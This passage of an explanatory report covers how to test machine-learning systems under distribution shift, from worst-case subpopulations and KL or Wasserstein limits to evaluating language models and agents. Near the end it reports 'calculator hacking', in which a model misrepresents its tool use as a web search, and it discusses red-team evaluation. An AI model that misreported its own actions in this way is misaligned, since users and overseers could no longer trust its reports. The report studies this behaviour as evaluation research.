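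Classifiers performed worse on images from Philips scanners and better on images from IDC scanners. Tests on generated images predicted the direction of both changes, but tests that altered brightness, contrast or sharpness did not. Across 18 classifiers, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93 for the generated images and 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations. On mammograms from three other scanners, the correlation for generated images was 0.69, and the predicted drop for one scanner was much smaller than the real one.

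The correlation of 0.93 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it pools nine classifiers that moved to Philips with nine that moved to IDC. A test that only distinguished these two groups would already correlate strongly with the real results. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of classifiers, was 0.49. This is slightly below the average of about 0.53 (81/153) expected from a test that separated the groups perfectly but ranked the classifiers within each at random. So there is good evidence that the images predict whether a change of scanner will hurt performance, but little evidence that they predict which classifier will handle the change best. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.83, when scanner and sex changed together.

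The generator also needs images from the new scanner, so it can't simulate a scanner that nobody has used yet. The images don't need diagnoses, which could save a hospital much of the labelling work.

### Replaying a shift seen after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can reproduce in tests the changes that actually occur. But correct answers arrive late, and the same change in the data can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, and more of them will leave. Or the software that combines two data tables may have failed and entered zeros for active listeners, who are no more likely to leave than before.

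Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of leavers it finds. One method reweights old customers to resemble the new data, assuming that the population changed. Another matches each new record to an old one and uses the old record's outcome, assuming that only the recording changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

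| What changed | Assume the old score still holds | Reweight old customers | Match records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Tables failed to combine | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works only when its assumption is right. With the wrong one, the operator would do better to assume that nothing had changed.

Their solution starts with an older batch of data for which the outcomes are known. The operator uses the system's logs to find out which data faults have occurred and how often, then introduces the same faults into the old batch. If the logs show that age is missing for 60% of current customers, the operator deletes it for about 60% of the old ones and fills the gaps as the live system does. Next, the operator reweights the old customers to match the current ones, using only variables that the faults haven't affected.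 The model's score on this altered batch estimates its current performance. Running the test again without one of the faults estimates how much fixing that fault would help.

On twelve public tabular datasets with simulated missing values, the combined method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. On the music data, the average errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points, respectively. The combined method was usually the best, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave the smallest error in F1.

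A simulated twelve-week run on the music data, with outcomes arriving after 37 days, shows what an operator could gain from the method. In week 6, a wrong table of payment types did more damage than the alarming number of customer profiles that failed to load, and fixing the profile failures would have helped little. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled from the week before, and neither the logged faults nor the reweighting reproduced the effect.

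The researchers introduced all the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified them correctly. Real logs will be less complete. The method also comes too late to help the first customers affected, though the operator can keep each reproduced shift as a test for later versions of the model.

### Letting each group supply a test

All these methods leave the provider in charge of the test data. Lopez-Paz and colleagues instead propose letting anyone with an interest in the system, including journalists, activists and the people it is used to judge, contribute a set of test cases. Each contributor sets the metric and the score that the system must reach. The system counts as fair only with respect to a named collection of tests, and only if it passes all of them. Contributors can keep their cases secret from the developer, who then can't train on them.

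A test may consist of a single case, so one unacceptable mistake can fail the whole system. Lopez-Paz and colleagues defend this with the example of software that labels a person as non-human, an error that would barely affect an average score. But single-case tests also let any contributor fail the system, which is harder to defend for a lending model that is bound to misjudge some people.

A rule that allows only real cases prevents people from constructing examples to produce whatever verdict they want. But it also prevents seasonal workers from submitting generated applications from a recession that hasn't happened, even though such a recession may be what worries them most.

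Contributors' demands can conflict. Say seasonal workers submit 100 past applicants who repaid and require the lender to approve at least 80, while debt advisers submit 100 who defaulted and require it to refuse at least 80. The lender approves anyone whose score reaches a cut-off:

| Cut-off | Repayers approved | Defaulters refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85 | 70 | Fails the advisers' test |
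| 50 | 76 | 78 | Fails both |
| 60 | 62 | 87 | Fails the workers' test |

Lopez-Paz and colleagues want each result listed separately and deliberately offer no formula for combining them. They expect the parties to discuss whether to improve the data or the model, narrow the model's use, or stop using machine learning for the task. Better data might settle this dispute, since a model with data on when the hotels close could perhaps pass both tests. If it couldn't, the parties would need a rule for deciding what to do, and the proposal has none. A better model also wouldn't help if two groups submitted the same application with opposite answers, because they would be disagreeing about who ought to get a loan.

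## How can one find the worst shift that is still plausible?

Hospital records, expert lists and contributed cases yield tests of shifts that somebody has already seen or imagined. A tester can instead specify how far the data might plausibly change and have a computer search within those limits for the most harmful change, though the result depends heavily on the limits.

Write P for the known distribution and ℓ for the loss, which is 1 when the system makes a mistake and 0 otherwise, so that the average loss is the error rate. The uncertainty set U is the collection of shifted distributions that the tester considers. The tester wants the highest error rate in that set:

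max E_Q[ℓ] over all Q in U.

Suppose a company has tested a diagnostic tool at one hospital, with these results:

| Patients | Share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 70% | 4% |
| 60 to 79 | 20% | 10% |
| 80 and over | 10% | 30% |

The average error rate is 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.8%. The company now wants to sell the tool to hospitals whose patients may be older. We assume for now that the error rate within each age group stays the same and only the mix of ages changes. If the mix can change without limit, the worst case is that every patient is over 80, and the error rate is 30%.

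Researchers in finance worked on the same problem earlier. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, point out that testers who handpick scenarios may overlook dangerous ones or choose ones too implausible to be informative. They propose a systematic search for the worst case among all sufficiently plausible scenarios.

### The worst subpopulation

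The company can limit the search by setting a minimum size. For example, it could ask how the tool performs on the worst subpopulation that contains at least half of the present patients. If it can select patients only by age group, it adds groups in order of error rate, starting with the highest: everyone over 80 (10% of all patients), everyone from 60 to 79 (20%), and enough younger patients to reach half (another 20%). The error rate is (0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) / 0.5 = 11.6%. The worst fifth consists of everyone over 80 and half of those from 60 to 79, with an error rate of (0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 20%.

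In finance this quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share p of cases. It has a convenient formula:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(μ − η)₊] / p }.

Here μ is the error rate of a patient's group, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The minimum occurs when η is the error rate of the last group used to fill the subpopulation. For the worst half, η is 4%, and the formula gives 4 + (0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 26) / 0.5 = 11.6%. Sorting by hand is easier with three groups, but the formula also works when a statistical model predicts the error rate from many variables.

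The minimum size p limits how much any group's share can grow, to at most a factor of 1/p. In the worst half, the age mix is 40/40/20, so both older groups have doubled their share. A company that expects no age group to more than double its share at the next hospital would choose p = 0.5. Doctors can judge such a limit without knowing the mathematics.

μ is the error rate of a group, not the result for a single patient, because a search that could select individual patients would pick out the tool's mistakes and be little help in identifying which hospitals to worry about. The worst half of patients would then have an error rate of 7.8 / 0.5 = 15.6%, and the worst 7.8% would have an error rate of 100%.

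A tester who searches many small groups can also mistake bad luck for a weakness. Suppose 50 groups of 40 patients all have a true error rate of 10%. The ten groups with the most observed errors will, by chance, have an average observed error rate of about 16.6%. The tester can avoid this mistake by using one part of the data to choose the subpopulation and another to measure performance on it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) corrects the estimate for such bias and gives an upper confidence bound, which a regulator could compare with a pass mark.

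### Limiting the distance from the known data

Breuer and Csiszár limit the search by relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For group shares p_i before the shift and q_i after it, the divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the age mix moves from 70/20/10 to 50/30/20, it is

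0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = 0.092 nats,

and the error rate rises to 11%. To find out whether another mix at the same distance would be worse, the tester can use the dual formula, which replaces the search over all distributions with a search over one number, λ:

max { E_Q[ℓ] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ } = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }.

The limit ρ is the radius of the uncertainty set. One gets the worst mix by multiplying each group's share by exp(ℓ/λ), where ℓ is now the group's error rate, and rescaling the products to add up to 100%. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. For a radius of 0.092 nats, λ is about 22.9 percentage points.

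| Patients | Old share | Factor | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.70 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 55% |
| 60 to 79 | 0.20 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 80 and over | 0.10 | 3.71 | 0.37 | 25% |

This mix has an error rate of 11.6%, the same as the worst half, but the two mixes differ. In this mix, the share of patients over 80 is 2.5 times the original, which the limit of one half would rule out. The worst half lies 0.192 nats from the original mix, about twice the allowed radius. The choice of limit therefore determines which hospitals the company prepares for, even when the error rate is the same.

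A shift of almost the same size can also lower the error rate. If the mix becomes 87/11/2, the divergence is 0.091 nats and the error rate falls to 5.2%.

The same calculation works for label shift, with diagnoses in place of age groups. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), a paper on combining several models, derives the worst mix of outcomes under a KL penalty, and the result is again an exponential tilt.

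If the hospital had no patients over 95, the KL divergence to any hospital that treats such patients would be infinite. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how much cases have to change, on average, to turn one dataset into the other. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) suggests using this distance to stress a credit model by raising applicants' debt-to-income ratios, or a diagnostic model by making its patients older.

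But very different changes can have the same average. Raising every applicant's debt ratio by 5 points produces an average change of 5 points, and so does raising a tenth of the ratios by 50 points. A search may also concentrate the allowed change on applicants close to a cut-off. If 5% of applicants are within 2 points of it, moving all of them across produces an average change of at most 0.1 points. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes how a generative model can turn such a search into new test cases by moving each case in a direction that increases the loss while penalizing the distance moved.

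### Letting only some things change

A hospital can start to order more blood tests without treating older patients. A search that may reweight everything ignores this, and may return a population that differs in both respects. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester name the variables whose distribution may change and hold the rest fixed. They split the distribution into three factors:

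P(Z) P(W | Z) P(V | W, Z).

For a diagnostic model, Z might be the patients' demographics and whether they are ill, W whether a doctor orders a certain test, and V everything else, including the test result. Only P(W | Z) may change. The search selects the worst subpopulation of a given size, but it must take the same proportion of patients from every combination of demographics and illness, so the age mix and the frequency of the disease stay the same while the pattern of test orders shifts.

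The team tried this on a model for diagnosing sepsis, with funding from the FDA. The data covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and the team set aside 10,000 patients for the evaluation. Doctors there ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to its estimated accuracy on that subpopulation, and well inside that estimate's 95% confidence interval.

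This is encouraging, since the estimate required only the second hospital's ordering rate and none of its patients' diagnoses. But the researchers used that rate to pick the size of the subpopulation, so they didn't show that a tester could have chosen the right size beforehand. They also checked only one new hospital, and they measured accuracy, which can be high even for a model that misses most sepsis cases, because only 2.1% of patients have sepsis.

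The search also found that test orders were less closely related to sepsis in the worst subpopulations. The warning for hospitals is therefore that the model would do worse in those that test widely than in those that test only patients who seem ill. This kind of search is limited to situations that occur in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that records from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care.

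Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) argue in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that even these restricted searches can return implausible shifts. In their example, doctors order a test for 73% of ill patients and 27% of healthy ones. Because 27% of ill patients are untested and 27% of healthy patients are tested, a search for the worst fifth can fill its selection entirely with untested ill patients and tested healthy ones. In the resulting population, doctors test every healthy patient and no ill ones.

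Their alternative is to describe each change with a few adjustable numbers, or parameters. The tester adds a number δ to the log-odds that a patient is tested, which is the logarithm of the probability of testing divided by the probability of not testing. The log-odds are about +1 for the ill patients and −1 for the healthy ones. Adding 1 to both raises the testing rates to 88% and 50%. If the tester lets the two groups change separately, but by no more than 1 in either direction, both rates can reach 50%, but healthy patients can't be tested more often than ill ones.

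To find the worst values of δ quickly, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function,

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ,

where the gradient g and the curvature H come from the original data. The approximation is best for small shifts.

One test of this search used a classifier that guesses gender from computer-generated faces. Thirty-one parameters controlled how often attributes such as glasses or baldness occurred in different groups, and the search could move them a combined distance of at most 2. Across 100 simulations, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

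A search that reweighted the original images directly found milder shifts. It estimated accuracy under them at 82.1%, but the true accuracy was 88.9%, apparently because the search had selected shifts for which its own estimate was badly wrong. A provider that can generate or collect fresh data from the worst shift should therefore measure performance on those data. Thams and colleagues could do so because they had a program that produced the faces. Their parameters don't cover changes in the pictures themselves, such as those that occur when a new camera photographs the same people differently.

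### The smallest shift that makes the system fail

Instead of fixing a radius and asking how bad the error can get, a tester can fix the error that counts as a failure and ask how small a shift would cause it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, do this for statistical results. Their s-value is

s = max exp(−D(Q‖P)) over all Q for which θ(Q) = 0,

where θ is the statistic of interest, for example the average benefit of a treatment. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the sign of the result. To apply this to a pass mark, one can let θ be the error rate minus the highest permitted error rate r. Then

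s = min over λ of E_P[exp(λ(ℓ − r))].

If the diagnostic tool's error rate must not exceed 15%, the nearest failing mix is about 43/19/38, at a distance of 0.29 nats, so s is 0.75. If the limit were 35%, s would be zero, because no mix of the three groups has an error rate above 30%.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from their own experience, treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. This is equivalent to a radius of −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats. At that distance, nearly half of the tool's patients could be over 80, which is realistic for a geriatric ward but not for most hospitals. They also say that a threshold should depend on the shift one expects.

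The s-value is more informative when only one variable may change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have almost the same regression line and the same p-value of 0.002. In the first set, s is 0.47 if the whole distribution may shift, but zero if only the distribution of the input x may. In the second set, s is 0.63 in both cases. The points in that set lie on a curve, so the slope of a straight line fitted to them depends on which values of x are common. The company could likewise calculate separate s-values for age and sex, and ask a new hospital first about whichever variable the tool is more sensitive to.

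In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest shift that makes a system fail, allowing the data to change in two ways at once. The search may alter a case, as a measurement error would, or give it more weight, as a change in the population would. The tester sets a penalty for each kind of change, θ₁ for altering cases and θ₂ for reweighting them.

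One study compared three ways of training a neural network to predict Californians' incomes. Training on deliberately altered inputs gave the most stable model when altering cases added little to the measured size of a shift, and training that emphasised high-loss cases gave the most stable one when reweighting cases added little. Data on health insurance and on Covid patients in Brazil showed a similar pattern. So a claim that one model needs a larger shift to fail than another is incomplete unless it states how much each kind of change counts. The mathematics does not determine how many dollars of error in a recorded income are equivalent to counting a person twice.

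Blanchet and colleagues also let the search alter one column at a time. The column that records whether someone is American Indian was among the five most sensitive for both models they examined. The network's accuracy for the racial group with the worst results was 72%, about 10 points lower than for others. Training the network to withstand changes in the American Indian column raised that group's accuracy more than training it to withstand changes in all racial columns. In these searches, the researchers looked for shifts that would raise the error rate from about 18% to 40%. Few pass marks would allow so large an increase, and a different column might be the most sensitive at an error rate of 25%.

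One can also combine the two approaches by fixing a target error rate and measuring how fast the error can rise above it as the shift grows. The paper on robust satisficing ensembles calls this rate fragility. With a target of 10%, the diagnostic tool's fragility is about 18.6 points per nat, so for every mix of the three groups its error rate in percent is at most 10 + 18.6 × D, where D is the size of the shift in nats.

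All of this makes it easier to judge whether a shift is plausible, though someone still has to make that judgement. Few people could say whether 0.29 nats is a realistic distance, but a hospital can check in its records whether 38% of its patients are over 80.

### How large should the uncertainty set be?

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes designing a practically meaningful uncertainty set as an open problem. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a larger radius can only worsen the existing error bounds, which hides the benefit of preparing for a larger shift. The paper derives error bounds for the new environment that show both effects. This theory offers limited help because someone still has to choose the radius. There are three main ways to do so.

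The company can use the largest past shift as its radius. Suppose it knows the age mix at 19 other hospitals and calculates how far each is from the hospital where it ran the test. If the next hospital comes from the same population of hospitals, it has a 95% chance of being no further away than the furthest of the 19. The company should compare hospitals only on the variables that may shift in the test, because chance differences look like large shifts in a detailed comparison. With k groups and n patients, a random sample lies on average about (k − 1)/(2n) nats from the true mix. For 50 groups and 500 patients, this is about 0.05 nats, more than half the distance between the 70/20/10 and 50/30/20 mixes.

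*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the radius vary with current conditions. It trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error, so the radius grows when forecasts are likely to be poor. For the 90% quantile, the training penalises a radius that is too small nine times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. The method then adjusts the radius to improve the decisions that depend on it. This makes sense for an investor, but a provider that adjusted its test radius to suit its own product would weaken the test.

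*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested an image classifier that names a set of possible labels instead of one. The limits on the shift were set so that the classifier reached its target on the mildest level of the ImageNet-C corruptions. There, the set contained the right label 90.7% of the time and had a median size of 2.5 labels. As the Wasserstein radius grew, the sets became much larger and so less useful. Because the limits were chosen using these corruptions, they may not fit other shifts, such as a new camera.

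Some methods instead calibrate the radius to cover the uncertainty in estimating a population from a sample. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a radius that shrinks towards zero as data from the target population accumulate. Such a radius suits a hospital with local data, but not a company whose data all come from its original hospital.

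**Expert limits.** Experts can state ranges directly. If doctors believe that at most 30% of patients at any customer's hospital will be between 60 and 79, and at most 20% older, the worst mix is 50/30/20 and the error rate is 11%. No distance is necessary. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) converts judgements about individual measurements into prices for a search. If there is a probability c that a measurement will change by no more than u, the price per unit of change is

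γ = −log(1 − c) / u.

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a new blood pressure cuff will change readings by at most 5 units. The penalty is then 2.30 / 5 = 0.46 per unit. The formula assumes that the chance of a change falls exponentially with its size, so a change of more than 10 units has a 1% probability. The paper uses these penalties to train models, but a tester could use them too.

If a tester asks experts for a region that contains, say, 95% of all scenarios, the size of that region depends on how many variables the tester includes. It extends 1.96 standard deviations from the mean for one normally distributed risk factor, but 4.28 for ten independent ones. A bank whose losses depend on only one of the ten would therefore more than double its worst case by adding the nine irrelevant factors. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), which Breuer co-wrote,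 identifies this problem and avoids it by limiting the distance from the expected scenario instead of the region's probability.

**The whole curve.** The tester can also leave the radius open and report the worst error for many values of it:

| Smallest subpopulation | Largest growth of any group's share | Worst age mix | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | none | 70/20/10 | 7.8% |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 62.5/25/12.5 | 8.8% |
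| 50% | 2 times | 40/40/20 | 11.6% |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 0/67/33 | 16.7% |
| 20% | 5 times | 0/50/50 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 10 times | 0/0/100 | 30.0% |

With a pass mark of 12%, the tool passes if no group's share grows by more than a factor of about 2.1. Each hospital can compare that factor with its own patient mix. Reporting the whole curve also prevents a provider from choosing a convenient radius after seeing the results. In the face experiment, the average drop was 3.8 points with a limit of 2 and 23 points with a limit of 8, so a provider reporting a single figure could have made the drop look small or large by choosing the limit. A regulator that has to approve or reject a product still needs one point on the curve.

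The three methods work best together. The company could report the curve, mark the distances of the hospitals it knows, and ask doctors whether future customers might fall beyond those distances. Bank stress testers already combine evidence in a similar way. Vallotto (2025), in a European Central Bank bulletin, uses both backward-looking and forward-looking indicators to assess how severe and plausible the scenarios in EU-wide stress tests are.

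### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Critics of these searches complain that the worst case combines features that never occur together. For example, in the diagnostic tool's worst mix at 0.092 nats, 25% of patients are over 80 and only 20% are between 60 and 79. That could happen at a hospital surrounded by nursing homes, but it would be unusual elsewhere. The company can rule it out by requiring at least three patients from 60 to 79 for every two over 80. The worst mix at the same distance is then 50/30/20, and the worst error rate falls only slightly, from 11.6% to 11%.

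Implausibility can be a serious problem, as when the search selects a shift in which every healthy patient is tested and no ill patient is. The remedy depends on what is implausible. A search that only reweights real records can't create an impossible patient, but it can combine real patients in proportions that no hospital would have. To prevent that, the tester has to fix some of the proportions or limit how far each can change. A search that alters cases can also create impossible patients, so it needs rules about which values can occur together.

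For numerical variables, a distance that takes correlations into account does some of this work automatically. The 2009 paper on stress scenarios uses one, the Mahalanobis distance. For two variables with correlation r that lie x and y standard deviations from their means, its square is

(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the number of tourists and hotel workers' wages have a correlation of 0.8. If both fall by two standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.1. If tourists fall by two and wages rise by two, it is 6.3, so a search with a limit of 3 would include the first scenario and exclude the second. If a tester specifies only the two-standard-deviation fall in tourists, the most plausible assumption is that wages fall by the expected 1.6 standard deviations. Both the distance and the expected wage change depend on past correlations, which can break down in a crisis.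 A distance based on earlier recessions would have ruled out the fall in overdue payments in 2020.

There is little evidence on whether worst cases are too pessimistic in practice. At the second hospital in the sepsis study, the worst-case estimate was about right. In the face experiment, random shifts did less harm than the worst-case shift of the same size, but real shifts aren't random. For example, hospitals that treat more people over 80 usually also treat more people in their seventies, and both changes raise the tool's error rate.

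A worst case may also be too mild. Thams and colleagues warn that it gives false confidence if the specified shifts leave out an important change. The diagnostic tool's worst case of 11.6% depends on the error rate in each age group staying constant. If a disease starts to show different symptoms in the very old and the tool's error rate for them rises from 30% to 45%, the error rate in the 50/30/20 mix is 14%, which is above the supposed worst case.

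A shift that is a small distance from the known data can also make rare losses much larger if the loss has no upper limit. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) constructs an example in which losses follow an exponential distribution before the shift. After the shift, two cases in 10,000 come from a copy of that distribution with much larger losses. The loss that one case in 10,000 exceeds can then rise from 9.2 to at least 19.2, although the KL divergence is at most 0.0032 nats and the Wasserstein distance at most 0.0039. An error rate could change by at most 4 percentage points at this KL divergence, because no case counts for more than one error. But a bank that measures losses in euros, or a hospital concerned about a few catastrophic mistakes, can't assume a shift is harmless because it is a small distance from the known data.

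More computing won't reveal a shift that the data contain no information about. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models that face shifts in directions absent from the training data. The worst-case error then can't be calculated from those data alone, and the best one can do is find the largest value compatible with them. Methods that rely on previously stable relations lose much of their advantage as the proportion of new shifts grows.

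The company can partly allow for this by letting the error rates vary as well as the age mix. If it assumes that each group's error rate might rise by half, to 6%, 15% and 45%, the worst overall error rate at 0.092 nats becomes 17.4%. The increase of one half is a guess until the company has labelled cases from at least one other hospital.

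## What is a realistic test for a language model or an agent?

The company with the diagnostic tool could measure a shift because it knew the age mix at its first hospital. A provider that builds on another company's large language model often can't inspect the training data, and users can ask the model almost anything. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a calendar, its own actions also change its later inputs.

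The provider can still compare the test with the use, even if it can't compare either with the training data. Write x₁ for the first request, a_t for the model's reply or action at step t, and h_t for everything up to that point. The probability of a whole interaction is

P(x₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × E(x₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × E(x₃ | h₂, a₂) × …

where π describes the model and E its surroundings, including users and tools. A fixed list of prompts settles only x₁. Two models that start from the same request may face different inputs by the third step, although P and E are the same for both.

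*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) sorts evaluation methods by whether a model influences the inputs it is tested on. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, while in a test with a simulated user or an A/B test with real users, each model helps produce its own inputs. Simulated users may also respond differently from real ones, so the three methods can rank two models differently even when all three are carried out correctly.

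Suppose the company with the interview software adds an assistant, built on another firm's language model, that reads CVs, answers recruiters' questions and books interviews. Its test could differ from its use in at least five ways:

| What shifts | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "List the candidates with a forklift licence." | "who can drive a forklift, need someone monday" |
| User population | Professional recruiters in Berlin | Hotel managers in Graz |
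| Task | Summarising CVs | Drafting rejection letters |
| Tools and environment | A simulated calendar that always responds | A real calendar that sometimes times out |
| Length of interaction | One question | Forty exchanges, some with earlier mistakes in them |

A small difference between simulated and real tools can greatly change how often an agent completes long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. An agent that fails at 2% of steps with simulated tools completes 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of its tasks. If real tools raise the failure rate to 4% per step, it completes only 13%.

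### Changing the question

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) altered multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with medical images. It tested six models, all of which have newer successors. The table gives GPT-5's results on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
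| Image removed, NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, 175 NEJM questions that can't be answered without it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, same 175 questions, no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, same 175 questions, with image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Image swapped so that a different option is right, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

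The third row is the strongest evidence. Guessing would give 20%, so GPT-5 was either exploiting patterns in the text or had seen some of the questions in training. Many of the questions are available online. The reordering results are weaker evidence. After reordering, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without images and eight more right with them. Gu and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of shortcuts and the gain as possibly chance, but both changes are small enough that they could be chance. Better evidence for shortcuts is that accuracy without images fell for every model in that test.

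Few clinics ask an AI system multiple-choice questions, but images can go missing, for instance when an upload fails. A good system should then say that it has no image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often declined to answer, so the test gave its lowest score to arguably the best behaviour. A specification that states the expected behaviour, as the ISO/IEC draft requires, would avoid this problem.

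*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) made changes closer to what patients write, such as adding emotional language. GPT-5's score on the study's own index fell from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest drop among four frontier models, while some models' scores rose. GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information. All four models were equally good at recognising which cases were urgent. A provider therefore can't claim robustness to wording in general after testing only one kind of rewording.

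### Test prompts and real users

Benchmarks may also contain questions that few users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmarks focused on science and fact lookup, while users more often wanted practical knowledge and structured explanations. A provider of climate advice that relied on these benchmarks would therefore leave a large shift in task untested.

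Real users also differ from one another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between OpenAI models and people who received free access in return for sharing their data. Seegmiller and Preum trained three small open models on prompts from one period, user group or place, then tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with a copy of the same base model trained on prompts from the new setting, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The study covered 192 pairs of settings.

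| New setting | Similarity of prompts (random samples score 0.96) | Model from the old setting loses | It wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

A model can lose most comparisons even if its replies are only slightly worse, so the average loss rate of 73% does not show how far quality fell. The similarity of the prompts does not predict the harm either. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the model lost twice as often when the shift was between user groups. One likely reason is that, in the comparisons over time, both models could be trained on prompts from the same earlier months.

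A win rate of 1 or 2% between two copies of one base model is surprisingly low, and it needs an independent check. Some of the gap between places may come from language, since the study was meant to include only English prompts but one of its Paris examples is in French.

### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with an existing product can take test inputs from that product's users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which they later measured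 in the same way.

For the release of GPT-5.4, the team recorded its final forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it had improved the method after the release. The forecasts were better than estimates from the company's usual collection of difficult prompts. Across the releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

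The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users, so that changes in what users asked could not affect the result. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

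Like the FDA's representative samples, a simulation of this kind can easily miss rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change one's mind. If p_u is the harm rate of an unsafe model and p_s that of an acceptable one, n harmless replies multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))ⁿ.

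A clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14 if the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

Privacy limits which conversations a developer can use. In its summary of the work, OpenAI says it automatically removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow such use. The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The sample would therefore miss a recruiter who uploads CVs through a business account.

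Outside testers rarely have access to such data. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the forecasts were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. But WildChat consists of chats from 2023 and 2024, so it is a doubtful stand-in for the work of current agents.

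### When the model can tell that it is in a test

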